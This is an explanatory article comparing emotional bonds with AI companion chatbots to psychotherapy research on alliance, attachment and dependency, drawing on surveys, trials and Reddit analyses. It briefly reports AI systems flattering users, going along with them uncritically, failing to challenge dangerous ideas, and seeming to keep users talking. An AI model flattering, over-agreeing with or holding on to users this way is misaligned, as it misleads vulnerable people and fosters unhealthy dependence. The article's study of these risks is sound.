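# Emotional bonds with AI companions, seen through psychotherapy research on alliance, rupture, dependency and termination

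## AI companions and the comparison with therapy

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, whether as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika, which gives each user a companion to name and get to know, and Character.AI, which hosts many characters, most of them written by users. Other people form the same kind of relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers mainly for work, study and everyday questions. Users confide in these chatbots and come to rely on them, and some grieve when a company alters or closes one.

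Psychotherapy is a much older arrangement in which a person confides in someone who does not confide back. Researchers have spent decades studying how the relationship between client and therapist forms, how it strains and recovers, when reliance on a therapist becomes a problem, and how to end treatment well. They call the agreement and bond between client and therapist the working alliance. Their concepts are more exact than "love" or "addiction", the words people usually use to talk about AI companions, but they may not fit, since a companion differs from a therapist in some obvious ways.

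### What the user meets

An AI companion is better defined by how a person uses it than by what the software can do, because the same product can be a companion to one person and a tool to another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition based on capability, which describes AI companions as robots or conversational agents with enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to keep up long-term relationships with users. Almost any current chatbot meets that definition, including one that a person uses only for spreadsheets. Defining companions by use also fits the way many of these bonds begin. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members, found that relationships emerged by accident rather than because users sought them.

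The user gets to know a persona, a character with a name, a manner, a remembered history and typical ways of responding. The persona's words come from a language model, which takes in text and generates a likely continuation, a fragment at a time. In most products a chat does not alter the model, so the model carries nothing over from one message to the next. Each time the user writes, the company's software assembles a new text for the model to continue. This text usually starts with instructions, often invisible to the user, which might specify that the character is called Mara, teases gently and never uses exclamation marks. Saved facts about the user follow, then the recent conversation, then the new message. The model generates a reply that fits all of it, and the product shows this to the user as Mara's reply.

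A companion's memory depends mostly on what the software puts into that text. A model can take in only so much at once, and two years of conversation will not fit. The software therefore saves notes or summaries, or searches old conversations, and inserts what seems relevant. If a companion asks about a sister's operation, the software has probably found a note about the sister. If the search misses the note, the companion appears to have forgotten her, even though the model and its instructions have not changed.

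Developers also add safety filters. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how developers commonly train a model to refuse certain requests and monitor conversations to catch harmful output before the user sees it. AISI is writing about misuse such as weapons development, but companies can apply the same methods to sex, self-harm or medical advice. To the user, a companion's filter may look like the character turning stiff mid-conversation and recommending a helpline.

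The company can change every one of these parts without asking the user, unless the user runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer. It can rewrite the instructions, replace the underlying model while keeping the name, delete or restructure the memory, and tighten or loosen the filters. Users have some say over the persona, but most keep the one the company chose. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of Americans who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes. In it, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 75% of people in Britain who use chatbots at least weekly keep the default tone.

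Companies do revise that manner, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree or praise) in 25% of conversations in which people sought guidance on relationships. The company wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways users push back, had the model produce two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles. In tests on relationship guidance, the next version, Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor, though Anthropic cautions that the versions also differed in other ways. Most people would call this an improvement, but a user who valued the old warmth might not. Users of other products protested when Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023 and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in 2025.

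### How many people use chatbots this way

The most careful figures for the United States come from the Pew Research Center. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots. One in ten adults had used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, which is 20% and 8% of chatbot users. In a country of roughly 270 million adults, 4% is about ten million people. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support at about double the rate of adults as a whole (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

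Other surveys give much higher numbers, and much of the gap comes from how their questions are worded. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", meaning that they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Of these users, 66% had used a chatbot for entertainment, 38% for personal advice, 20% for companionship when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. The 20% who used one for companionship when lonely make up a little over 5% of internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. The two surveys therefore give similar figures for companionship in the narrow sense, and the 27% figure is higher because it includes much broader uses.

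Estimates also vary when surveys ask specifically about companion apps. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, 35% said they had tried such an app but only 8% called themselves frequent users. Pew found that 3% of adults used Character.ai, one of the best-known companion apps, so some of Verasight's respondents may have counted ordinary chatbots as companion apps. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 20% had used an AI companion at least once, nearly a third of them only once or twice. Among their weekly chatbot users, 31% sought personal and emotional support at least occasionally. These figures are probably too high, because Enock and Margetts recruited through an online panel and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey that they cite. In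 a separate British survey of 2,028 people, AISI found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily.

In these surveys, trying a chatbot for comfort or company is common, but only 4% to 10% of adults do it regularly, depending on the question.

Companies' own logs give far lower figures, but they measure shares of traffic rather than shares of users. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reported Anthropic's count that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional or personal, with companionship and roleplay together at 0.5%. For ChatGPT, UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of OpenAI's research, gives 1.9% of messages for relationships and personal reflection. A person who sends forty messages about work and one about a divorce has still talked to a chatbot about a divorce. Even 1.9%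 of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages is nearly 50 million messages a day.

Most of this use happens on general-purpose assistants. Among Rainie and Husser's respondents, 54% used ChatGPT more than any other chatbot, 27% used Google's Gemini most, and 1% named Character.AI. These respondents are a broad group, and people in long romantic relationships with a chatbot may well favour other products. But a study or law that covers only apps sold as companions will still miss many of the people concerned.

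### Why compare it with therapy?

Horton and Wohl introduced the term "parasocial interaction" for the one-sided but emotionally charged ties that audiences form with people on radio and television who do not know them. The term does not fully fit AI companions because, as Hwang and colleagues note, a chatbot can talk back.

Friends respond to each other and take turns giving support. One respondent quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center said that "giving to others is a very important element in real relationships" and that AI gets nothing from its users' regard. In therapy, nobody expects the client to give in that way. The client confides in the therapist and may come to rely on them. The therapist offers attention, skill and often real concern, but mostly keeps their own troubles private and does not rely on the client for comfort. The client can also lose the therapist when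 treatment ends or the therapist moves away. A user of an AI companion is in much the same position, but also cannot be sure that the companion is capable of feeling concern.

Three differences could invalidate the comparison. The first is that users of AI companions have no treatment contract, only terms of service. A client and a therapist agree, at least roughly, on the problem, how to treat it, how often to meet and at what price, and in most countries the therapist answers to a professional body. Because nobody has set a goal for the companion's user to reach, the relationship has no obvious end point.

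Many therapists see a client for an hour or so a week, while AI companions are available day and night at little or no cost. Hwang and colleagues add that users need not worry about annoying them. This constant availability may be a great relief to someone awake at three in the morning, but it may also give that person less practice at managing alone. The debate about dependency is largely about which effect is bigger. Availability also depends on the company. When Character.AI's service failed for a time one June day, AISI recorded a surge of posts on the product's Reddit forum, from the usual 33 or so an hour to more than thirty times as many.

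The third difference is that an AI companion has a commercial owner. Therapists charge money too, and one in private practice earns more if a client stays longer. But a therapist deals with the client personally and can lose their licence, whereas a company designs the persona, sees the data from millions of conversations and can adjust the persona to increase revenue. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported OpenAI data showing a steady shift from work towards personal use on consumer accounts, and observed that the shift could help the company's new advertising business. Anthropic, itself an AI company, has identified the risk that business incentives lead AI systems to exploit users' emotions for engagement or revenue. Among Rainie and Husser's respondents, 27% reported that their chatbot at times seemed to want to keep them talking, though this impression doesn't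 establish what any company intended.

### How to read the evidence

Much of the research on AI companions is correlational. Researchers survey users and find, for example, that heavy use and loneliness go together. They cannot tell from a single survey whether companions make people lonely, lonely people seek out companions, or something else, such as illness or bereavement, causes both. The first part of Hwang and colleagues' research was a survey of this kind, with 303 companion users.

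Following the same people over time helps because it shows what came first. Hwang and colleagues had 110 of their users talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, the users' perceptions of it began to converge on their perceptions of their own companions, a change that a single survey could not have detected. Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who answered, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Those who dropped out may have been doing better or worse than those who stayed. The researchers estimated who tends to drop out and adjusted the results statistically, but any such adjustment relies on assumptions about people nobody could question. A third factor could also cause both the earlier use and the later unhappiness.

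A randomised trial deals with that problem directly. Researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a large enough difference at the end was probably caused by the chatbot. But researchers are limited in what they can assign. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app that its makers built around the science of well-being, and a good result for Flourish is weak evidence about a romantic character on another platform. Researchers also can't assign someone to have loved a companion for two years, and it would be hard to justify taking a companion away from someone to see what happens.

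When companies take AI companions away, researchers can compare what users write before and after. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates, one to Replika and one to ChatGPT. Because the company picked the date, a sudden jump in expressions of grief is unlikely to come from something in the users' own lives. It is harder to say what the jump means for users in general, because people choose whether to post on Reddit and upset people have more reason to do so. Words such as "depressed" are also not a diagnosis. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight companion communities and found that only 45% concerned the poster's own relationship with a chatbot, even though the search terms favoured the language of attachment.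 A count of angry posts may therefore include many complaints about the product that have little to do with losing a companion.

Interview studies are the smallest and the most detailed. For example, *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports interviews with people who have mental health disorders about why they turn to chatbots day to day and where they think such support should stop. Interviews like these can show what users mean by "support" or "loss", which researchers have to assume in advance when they write a questionnaire. A couple of dozen interviews cannot establish how common an experience is or whether the chatbot caused it.

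## The working alliance and whether people form one with chatbots

The questionnaire that chatbot researchers usually borrow from psychotherapy is based on the American psychologist Edward Bordin's 1979 definition of the working alliance. Bordin divided the alliance into agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond. Goals are what the client and therapist want the treatment to change. Tasks are what they do during and between sessions to bring about that change. The bond is the trust, liking and respect between them.

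A client can have one part of the alliance without another. Suppose a man who is afraid of flying wants to fly to his daughter's wedding, and his therapist agrees to work toward that. The therapist suggests listening to recordings of engine noise at home. The man may like his therapist a great deal and still think the recordings are a waste of time. They have a bond and a shared goal but no agreement on tasks, so he probably won't listen to the recordings.

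Bordin thought that alliances also form outside therapy, such as between teacher and student, wherever one person seeks change and another offers to help. Many users of AI companions are not trying to change anything, so they do not meet this condition.

The questionnaire is the Working Alliance Inventory–Short Revised, or WAI-SR. The client rates 12 statements from 1 to 5, four for each of Bordin's parts (goal, task and bond). One goal statement is that client and therapist "agree on what is important for me to work on". One task statement is that "the way we are working with my problem is correct", and one bond statement is that the therapist likes the client. Researchers average the four ratings for each part, and all 12 for an overall score.

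### How far the alliance goes with recovery

Clients with a stronger alliance tend to do better by the end of therapy. Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024), in *Psychotherapy Works*, summarise a meta-analysis that pooled 295 studies and more than 30,000 courses of therapy. Most of the studies measured the alliance once during treatment and compared it with the outcome at the end. The correlation was .278, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this gives about .08, so differences in alliance account for roughly 8% of the variation in outcomes.

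A common way to make the eight per cent concrete is to split clients at the median on both alliance and outcome. Out of every 100 clients with an above-median alliance, about 64 would then do better than the median client, compared with 36 out of every 100 with a below-median alliance. (The sum is 50 plus or minus half of 27.8.) This method slightly overstates the difference because it treats alliance and outcome as if each had only two levels. If both follow a bell curve, the same split gives about 59 against 41. On either estimate, many clients with a poor alliance recover, and many with a good one do not. Other meta-analyses that Flückiger and colleagues cite find comparable links for couples, for groups, and for children and adolescents.

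Researchers disagree about what the correlation between alliance and outcome means. Early improvement could be producing the good alliance, since someone who starts sleeping properly after two sessions has good reason to think well of the therapist. Differences between clients before therapy starts could also explain it. A person with milder problems, or one who trusts people easily, may get on with almost any therapist and recover under almost any treatment.

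Differences between clients at intake seem to explain little of the correlation between alliance and outcome. In 66 studies that calculated the correlation with and without adjusting for these differences, the adjustment lowered it only from .25 to .22. Studies can adjust only for characteristics they measured, but it would be surprising if unmeasured ones explained all of the remaining correlation. Flückiger and colleagues also report that some therapists build better alliances than others on average, and that their clients do somewhat better. A client's trusting nature can't easily explain that, since each therapist sees many clients.

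Early improvement is harder to rule out with a single measurement, so some researchers measure both alliance and symptoms at every session to see which improves first. A reanalysis of individual clients' data from 17 such studies found that, early in therapy, a stronger alliance predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, and fewer symptoms also predicted a stronger alliance. The sceptics are therefore right that feeling better improves the alliance, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

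Session-by-session studies are not experiments, because researchers cannot randomly assign clients to trust a therapist. A new job or a new drug between sessions could improve both a client's mood and their ratings of the alliance. Flückiger and several co-authors also carried out much of the research they summarise, and they have long argued that the relationship matters more than the type of therapy. The alliance probably helps clients recover, by a modest amount, and recovery probably strengthens the alliance in turn.

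### What chatbot users report

The largest set of alliance scores for a chatbot comes from Woebot, an app that took users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Conversations lasted five to ten minutes a day. For *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), all five of whom worked for Woebot Health, replaced "therapist" with "Woebot" in the WAI-SR and had the app ask the questions. About a fifth of eligible users, 36,070 adults, answered within five days of starting. Their average bond score was 3.84, compared with 4.0 for individual CBT and 3.8 for group CBT in earlier studies. The title's phrase "human-level bonds" refers to this comparison.

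Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, did much the same with Wysa, a similar app that lets people type freely. They invited 67,215 new users, of whom 1,205 agreed, finished the questionnaire and showed signs of anxiety or depression. These users' average scores were 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond. Three days later, 226 of them answered again and scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Two of the four authors worked for Wysa.

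These figures give limited support to the term "human-level." Both teams compared their results with the same two studies of human therapy, one of 88 outpatients and the other of 26 people in group treatment for tinnitus. They also took their threshold for a "high" bond, 3.45, from the tinnitus study. The patients in both studies had been in treatment for weeks, while the app users had barely begun, and neither team tested the differences statistically. App users were also asked for ratings only after several days, so people who disliked the apps could already have deleted them.

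Even so, the high scores are surprising given how simple the software was. Both apps relied mainly on conversation paths that their developers had written in advance, not modern language models. Woebot often had users pick from a menu of replies, and it repeatedly told them it was a robot.

Clare, a voice and text service from the Berlin company clare&me, uses language models. In *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025) asked 348 people to rate their alliance with Clare three to five days after an introductory phone call with the bot that lasted only three to six minutes. The average rating was 3.76, and people who were lonelier, more anxious or more depressed gave higher ratings. Schäfer was affiliated with clare&me at the time.

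Surprisingly, the users who stayed in the study longest had given the lowest alliance ratings at the start. The follow-up paper, *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026), found that only 53 of the 348 users were still using Clare and answering questionnaires after four weeks, and only 21 after eight. In the first days, the 53 had given an average rating of 3.20, compared with 3.76 for all 348, so those who dropped out before four weeks must have averaged nearly 3.9. The 21 had started lower still, at 2.91.

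In therapy, a good early alliance is supposed to keep clients from dropping out, but the Clare users who reported the best alliance were the most likely to leave. Distress may explain some of this, because more distressed users gave higher ratings and also left sooner. Still, a score associated with leaving is a poor sign of a lasting relationship. Among the 53 who stayed, the average rating rose slightly to 3.40, and those who sent more messages tended to rate the alliance lower.

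The people in a Belgian survey are probably closer to the users of AI companions, since most of them talked to ordinary ChatGPT. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 276 members of the public and 73 psychology students who used chatbots for mental health support. About one in seven of the public sample used them for company or to feel less lonely. The university researchers chose a six-item scale written for digital tools, with two statements for each of Bordin's parts of the alliance, each rated from 1 to 7. The public averaged 29.11 out of 42 and the students 26.37, or about 4.9 and 4.4 per statement. Since 4 is neutral, these users agreed only mildly that they had an alliance. In both groups, people with higher scores used chatbots more often, the reverse of the pattern for messages to Clare. A survey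 that recruits existing users also misses people who tried a chatbot once and felt nothing.

### Two randomised trials

None of these studies had a control group, but a randomised trial of Therabot did. Therabot is a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College that its developers trained in CBT techniques. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions fell further with Therabot than on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). On the alliance, Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants felt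 able to trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional.

The two results together don't show that the alliance caused the improvement. Because the trial didn't randomize how close participants felt to Therabot, only whether they got it, they may have improved because of the CBT exercises and then come to like the chatbot that provided them. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, since the people on it get no treatment.

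In *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024) tested Fido, a Polish-language chatbot they had built to teach CBT techniques. They randomly assigned 81 young adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety to two weeks with either Fido or chapters from *Mind Over Mood*, a CBT self-help book. Both groups improved by similar amounts. The researchers had predicted an alliance score of at least 4 for Fido, but the score was 2.71.

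The people given a book did just as well as those who used Fido, even though a book can't like or respect its reader, so there is no sign that a relationship with Fido added anything to the exercises. However, Fido's users spent less time on it, about 79 minutes against 118 for the readers, so they may have got more out of each minute. The study also had no waiting-list group, so we can't tell how many people in either group would have felt better anyway.

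The WAI-SR scores for the four chatbots with published averages look like this:

| Chatbot | Study | People | When | Goals | Tasks | Bond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Darcy and colleagues | 36,070 | within 5 days | 3.25 | 2.99 | 3.84 | 3.36 |
| Wysa | Beatty and colleagues | 1,205 | within 5 days | 3.62 | 3.33 | 3.98 | 3.64 |
| Clare | Schäfer and colleagues | 348 | after 3–5 days | 3.73 | 3.74 | 3.82 | 3.76 |
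| Fido | Karkosz and colleagues | 36 | after 2 weeks | – | – | 3.25 | 2.71 |

### Whether the scale measures the same thing

Users of Woebot and Wysa rated the bond highest and the tasks lowest. Woebot's highest-rated item was mutual respect, at 4.20. The lowest, at 2.53, was the statement that the sessions had made the user clearer about how to change. Some of that gap is due to timing, since few people learn how to change in five days. But it also fits a message that one Wysa user typed: "Honestly, you are not really helping, so talk tomorrow." This person apparently had some kind of bond with Wysa but saw little use in what they were doing together.

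The goal and task items hardly made sense for Fido. Karkosz and colleagues explain that Fido doesn't set goals or tasks, because users decide these as they go along. They therefore reported the bond score separately as well as the total. With a total of 2.71 and a bond score of 3.25, the goal and task items must have averaged about 2.4. This low average could mean that users disagreed with Fido about the work, or that they were rating an agreement nobody had tried to reach.

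A total score can hide differences between the bond, goals and tasks. If one user gives a companion 4.5 for the bond and 2 each for goals and tasks, and another gives it 2.83 for all three, both average 2.83. A researcher who sees only the totals would call their alliances equal, even though the first user may be devoted to the companion and the second may delete it next week. The Belgian figures have this problem, because a total of 29 could come from almost any mixture of the three scores.

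The bond items are also hard to interpret, because all four concern whether Woebot likes, respects, appreciates and cares about the user, though the respect item runs both ways. None covers whether the user would miss Woebot. With a human therapist, each statement is either true or false, and the client guesses which. A Woebot user who is rather fond of it might still give a 1 because software can't like anyone, and another might give a 5 because Woebot's lines are friendly. The company behind a companion app could raise all four scores by instructing the persona to express affection more often.

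High alliance scores may also reflect satisfaction with the product. In the Fido trial, users' alliance scores correlated at .79 with how far they felt understood, which is arguably part of an alliance, but also at .77 with how acceptable they found the app overall, which is not. The second correlation is far stronger than the .278 between alliance and recovery in therapy. With only about three dozen users, the trial's figures are imprecise, but the overlap is large enough to be a concern. Schäfer and colleagues likewise suspect that the ratings may pick up expectations, satisfaction or a tendency to see software as human.

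A chatbot that makes people feel cared for might still help them, if that feeling is what helps. Clients in therapy can't directly observe what their therapists think or feel. Much of the research on human alliances relies on what clients believe about their therapists, and those beliefs are correlated with recovery whether or not they are correct.

One test of the reply is whether alliance scores predict recovery with chatbots as they do with therapists. The evidence so far is thin. In the Clare follow-up, no correlation between alliance and depression, anxiety, loneliness or social anxiety was stronger than .20, but with only 53 people, a true correlation of .278 could easily come out that low. Schäfer and colleagues noted in their first paper that some studies of internet-delivered CBT, which often involves a human helper, found a link between alliance and outcome, while others found none.

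Asking people to describe their experience in their own words avoids some of the problems with the scale. For *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, 2025), 26 university students used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, kept a diary and gave weekly interviews. Eighteen described a bond, or at least a "light bond", with one or both of the apps, and eight described none. Whether they felt a bond often depended on how well the chatbot suited them. Some wanted it to lead the conversation and others wanted to lead it themselves. They also cared whether its advice and activities worked, which is close to what Bordin meant by tasks. So the questionnaire probably doesn't create the feeling of a bond, but even when people can talk about anything, a third of them may report no connection.

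### Can a companion without a goal offer an alliance?

A woman might talk to her AI companion every evening about her day, feel that it likes her, and look forward to their conversations. By Bordin's definition she has a bond but no working alliance, because nobody has asked what she wants to change, and she may not want to change anything. On the WAI-SR she would have to rate the statement that she and the companion "collaborate on setting goals for this program", even though she isn't in a program.

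This matters when companies or users cite the therapy research. The correlation of .278 comes from treatments in which a therapist and client worked on a problem together, and from scores that usually include goals and tasks. It can't show whether a bond alone improves mental health, with a chatbot or a person. Heinz and colleagues, whose own chatbot did well, distinguished bonding from treatment, writing that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

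She might fairly answer that she never asked for treatment. Most friendships have no agreed goal, and few people would call them failed alliances. If she enjoys the conversations, that is a reason to have them, though not the reason found in therapy research.

Some users do have goals, even on products that nobody designed for the purpose. One person in the Belgian survey used a chatbot "to challenge myself and my thoughts", asking whether a bad feeling was justified and how to get out of it. This person had both a goal and a task, and the task is fairly standard in CBT. Others used chatbots between appointments with a therapist. Wysa's users were similarly varied. *AI therapy works best when patients feel emotionally connected to chatbot* (2025), a Health Tech World article on a University of Sussex study of feedback from 4,000 Wysa users, reported that people called the app a "friend, companion,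 therapist and occasionally partner".

A chatbot's design also makes a difference. In Clare's introductory call, users rank their problems and goals, and Clare is the only chatbot in the table whose goal and task scores come close to its bond score. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) reports on 88 caregivers in Argentina and Paraguay who used a chatbot called Pat alongside an online parenting group. Human therapists ran the group, assigned modules to complete with Pat each week and checked how people were getting on. Pat's alliance score was about 4.1 at weeks four and eight, higher than any in the table.

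That looks like good evidence for goals and tasks, but the caregivers had also signed up for a course with real therapists and other parents, and may have been rating the whole experience. There was no control group, and at least one author is affiliated with the company behind Pat. Still, Pat shows that an alliance with a chatbot could involve a problem everyone has named, assigned work, and a person who notices if the work isn't done.

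Most AI companions have none of that, and when a user supplies a goal, a companion that tends to please may agree too easily. Therapists sometimes think a client has picked the wrong goal, and the two of them have to argue it out. Several of the Belgian respondents liked that chatbots went along with them, and Bernaerts and colleagues categorized their answers as "compliance and docility". Such a user could truthfully give a chatbot the highest score for agreement on goals. Runyu Shi, one of the Sussex researchers, warned that vulnerable people can get stuck in a loop in which the chatbot fails to challenge dangerous ideas.

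Somebody also has to remember the goal. If a client says in September that he wants to phone his brother and still hasn't by October, his therapist will remember and may ask what happened. An AI companion can do this only if the goal is in its saved notes. Otherwise, the user has to keep track of it alone, much as the readers of *Mind Over Mood* did.

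## Attachment and dependency

A client can give a therapist the highest ratings on the bond items of the WAI-SR and still hardly think of the therapist after the last session. Attachment theory, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain why young children need particular adults, is about ties that people find much harder to lose.

### What makes a bond an attachment

*AI in Psychotherapy* gives Bowlby's 1969 definition of attachment as an emotional bond in which a person seeks to be close to someone, feels safe in their presence, uses them as a secure base for exploring, and feels distress at separation. For example, a toddler in a playground keeps her father in sight, runs to him when she falls, climbs higher because he is there, and cries if he walks off.

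A user with this kind of bond would want to talk to the companion often, turn to it when upset and feel calmer afterwards, and grieve or worry when it was unavailable. The companion would also act as a secure base, making the user braver elsewhere. For example, a companion that soothes a man after every row with his brother is a secure base only if he then feels more able to ring his brother.

Someone can like a companion and spend an hour with it every evening without being attached to it. If the app closed, they might be annoyed for a day and then watch television instead. Hours of use alone don't show whether someone is attached. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in managing emotions.

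A parasocial tie to a television presenter falls short too, because the presenter can't comfort a fan after a bad day. Chatbots come closer. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) accept that people and chatbots can influence each other and have frequent, varied conversations over time, as people in close relationships do. A Harvard article on De Freitas's research calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", because they answer instantly, affirm steadily and rarely reject anyone. According to the article, Replika users rated their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. These are good reasons to expect attachment, but users can feel close to a companion without using it for all four functions.

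In a behavioural addiction, such as gambling, a person loses control over an activity and carries on despite the damage. Researchers look for signs such as conflict, when the activity crowds out work or family, and relapse after attempts to stop. Distress when a companion app goes down could be a sign of addiction or of attachment. Asking whether the user would accept a substitute may help to tell them apart. A gambler who can't get into one casino will usually try another, but a toddler who has lost her father won't accept a stranger in his place. Similarly, a user who moves to a rival app within the hour may be addicted to chatting, while one who wants only the original companion back is showing something closer to attachment.

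### What researchers have established so far

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a critical review of 12 studies by Impram, Szabo and colleagues in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, and that their involvement varies widely. But the studies do not yet show that users meet the full definition of either psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

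This is a judgement about the evidence, and some users may still be attached in Bowlby's sense. To show that they are, researchers would have to look for all four functions in the same people. Questionnaires on closeness and collections of posts about grief don't do that. The secure base is probably the hardest function to study, because it concerns what users do when they are not chatting.

Others think the case for addiction is already strong. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research there on 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried they might be. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction and found three main patterns: role playing in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless rounds of questions and answers. Karen Shen, the first author, called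 the paper "the first to make a strong case for AI addiction".

The posts show that some people feel unable to control their chatbot use, but they can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose only posts about addiction. Two of the three patterns also don't require any bond with a persona. For example, someone who stays up until four in the morning asking ChatGPT about Roman history may have a problem with chatbots without being attached to one.

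Researchers add to the confusion when they mislabel what they measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence, five of which used addiction frameworks to study something closer to attachment.

The same review offers some evidence about who is most at risk. One of the three studies that did treat the problem as attachment linked problematic use to an anxious attachment style, a tendency to fear rejection and seek reassurance. Two linked it to loneliness and one to social anxiety. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites other research in which people with anxious or avoidant styles were more likely to engage emotionally with chatbots and see them as reliable support. In a survey of 277 companion users, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet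 for Loneliness*, also found that intimacy with a companion varied with attachment style and age.

People who fear rejection may understandably value a companion that never rejects them. But the evidence for these links comes mostly from surveys, and anxious people may report more problems with the same amount of use because they worry more about their habits. The review found inconsistent results on whether constant availability contributes to problematic use. Seeing a chatbot as warm, trustworthy, sentient or emotionally intelligent was more consistently associated with it.

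### Dependency on a therapist

Psychotherapists have their own term for relying on a helper, care dependency, and a questionnaire to measure it. Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018), in *Patients' care dependency in mental health care*, developed the Care Dependency Questionnaire with 742 outpatients in the Netherlands. Patients rate 18 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (fully agree). The statements form three subscales:

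- **Submissive dependency** (five items) is reliance on the therapist's guidance. One item reads "I present all my decisions to my therapist".
- **Need for contact** (four items) is the wish to stay in touch and the dread of ending, as in "I will miss the contact with my therapist once the treatment has finished".
- **Lack of perceived alternatives** (nine items) is the belief that nothing else would help, as in "Only my therapist can help me with my problems".

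Geurtzen and colleagues also tested items about closeness, such as "My therapist really understands me". They dropped these items, which correlated only weakly (.24) with the statement "I am dependent on my treatment" and which they judged to describe a normal, healthy bond. A perceived lack of alternatives had the strongest correlation with that statement, at .60. Patients' sense of being dependent therefore has less to do with how close they feel to the therapist than with whether they think anything else is likely to work.

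More dependent patients had a better working alliance, with correlations of about .3 for goals, tasks and bond. The researchers had expected the opposite. More dependent patients also had more severe symptoms (.21) and less hope and confidence (−.22). These correlations are modest and come from a single survey, which only about a quarter of the patients approached agreed to take.

These results have at least two possible explanations. Dependency might make patients worse by reducing their confidence, or patients who are more ill might need more help and be right to rely more on the therapist. If those patients trust their therapist, a good alliance and a high dependency score would go together. Both explanations may be true, but for different patients.

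Geurtzen and colleagues suggest that treatment itself could produce dependency through a "derogation effect". People in romantic relationships tend to rate other possible partners as less attractive than they otherwise would. Similarly, a patient who has a skilled listener every week may start to find her sister's advice clumsy, so she stops asking for it, and soon the therapist seems to be the only person who can help.

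There is only slight evidence of derogation, in which patients come to think less of their friends during treatment. Patients who saw fewer alternatives reported less support from friends and family, but the correlation was only −.12. Causation could also run the other way, since people with unsupportive families have fewer alternatives to begin with. To show derogation, researchers would have to follow patients from the start of treatment and see whether their opinion of the same friends fell.

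The derogation effect may be more likely with AI companions than in therapy. Few patients expect friends to do a therapist's job, but an AI companion offers what friends offer and is never tired or busy. After months of instant, attentive replies, a user could find a friend cold for answering the next day with a thumbs-up. This risk is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it yet, and it would not apply to users who have no such friends.

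### Does dependency make treatment work or get in its way?

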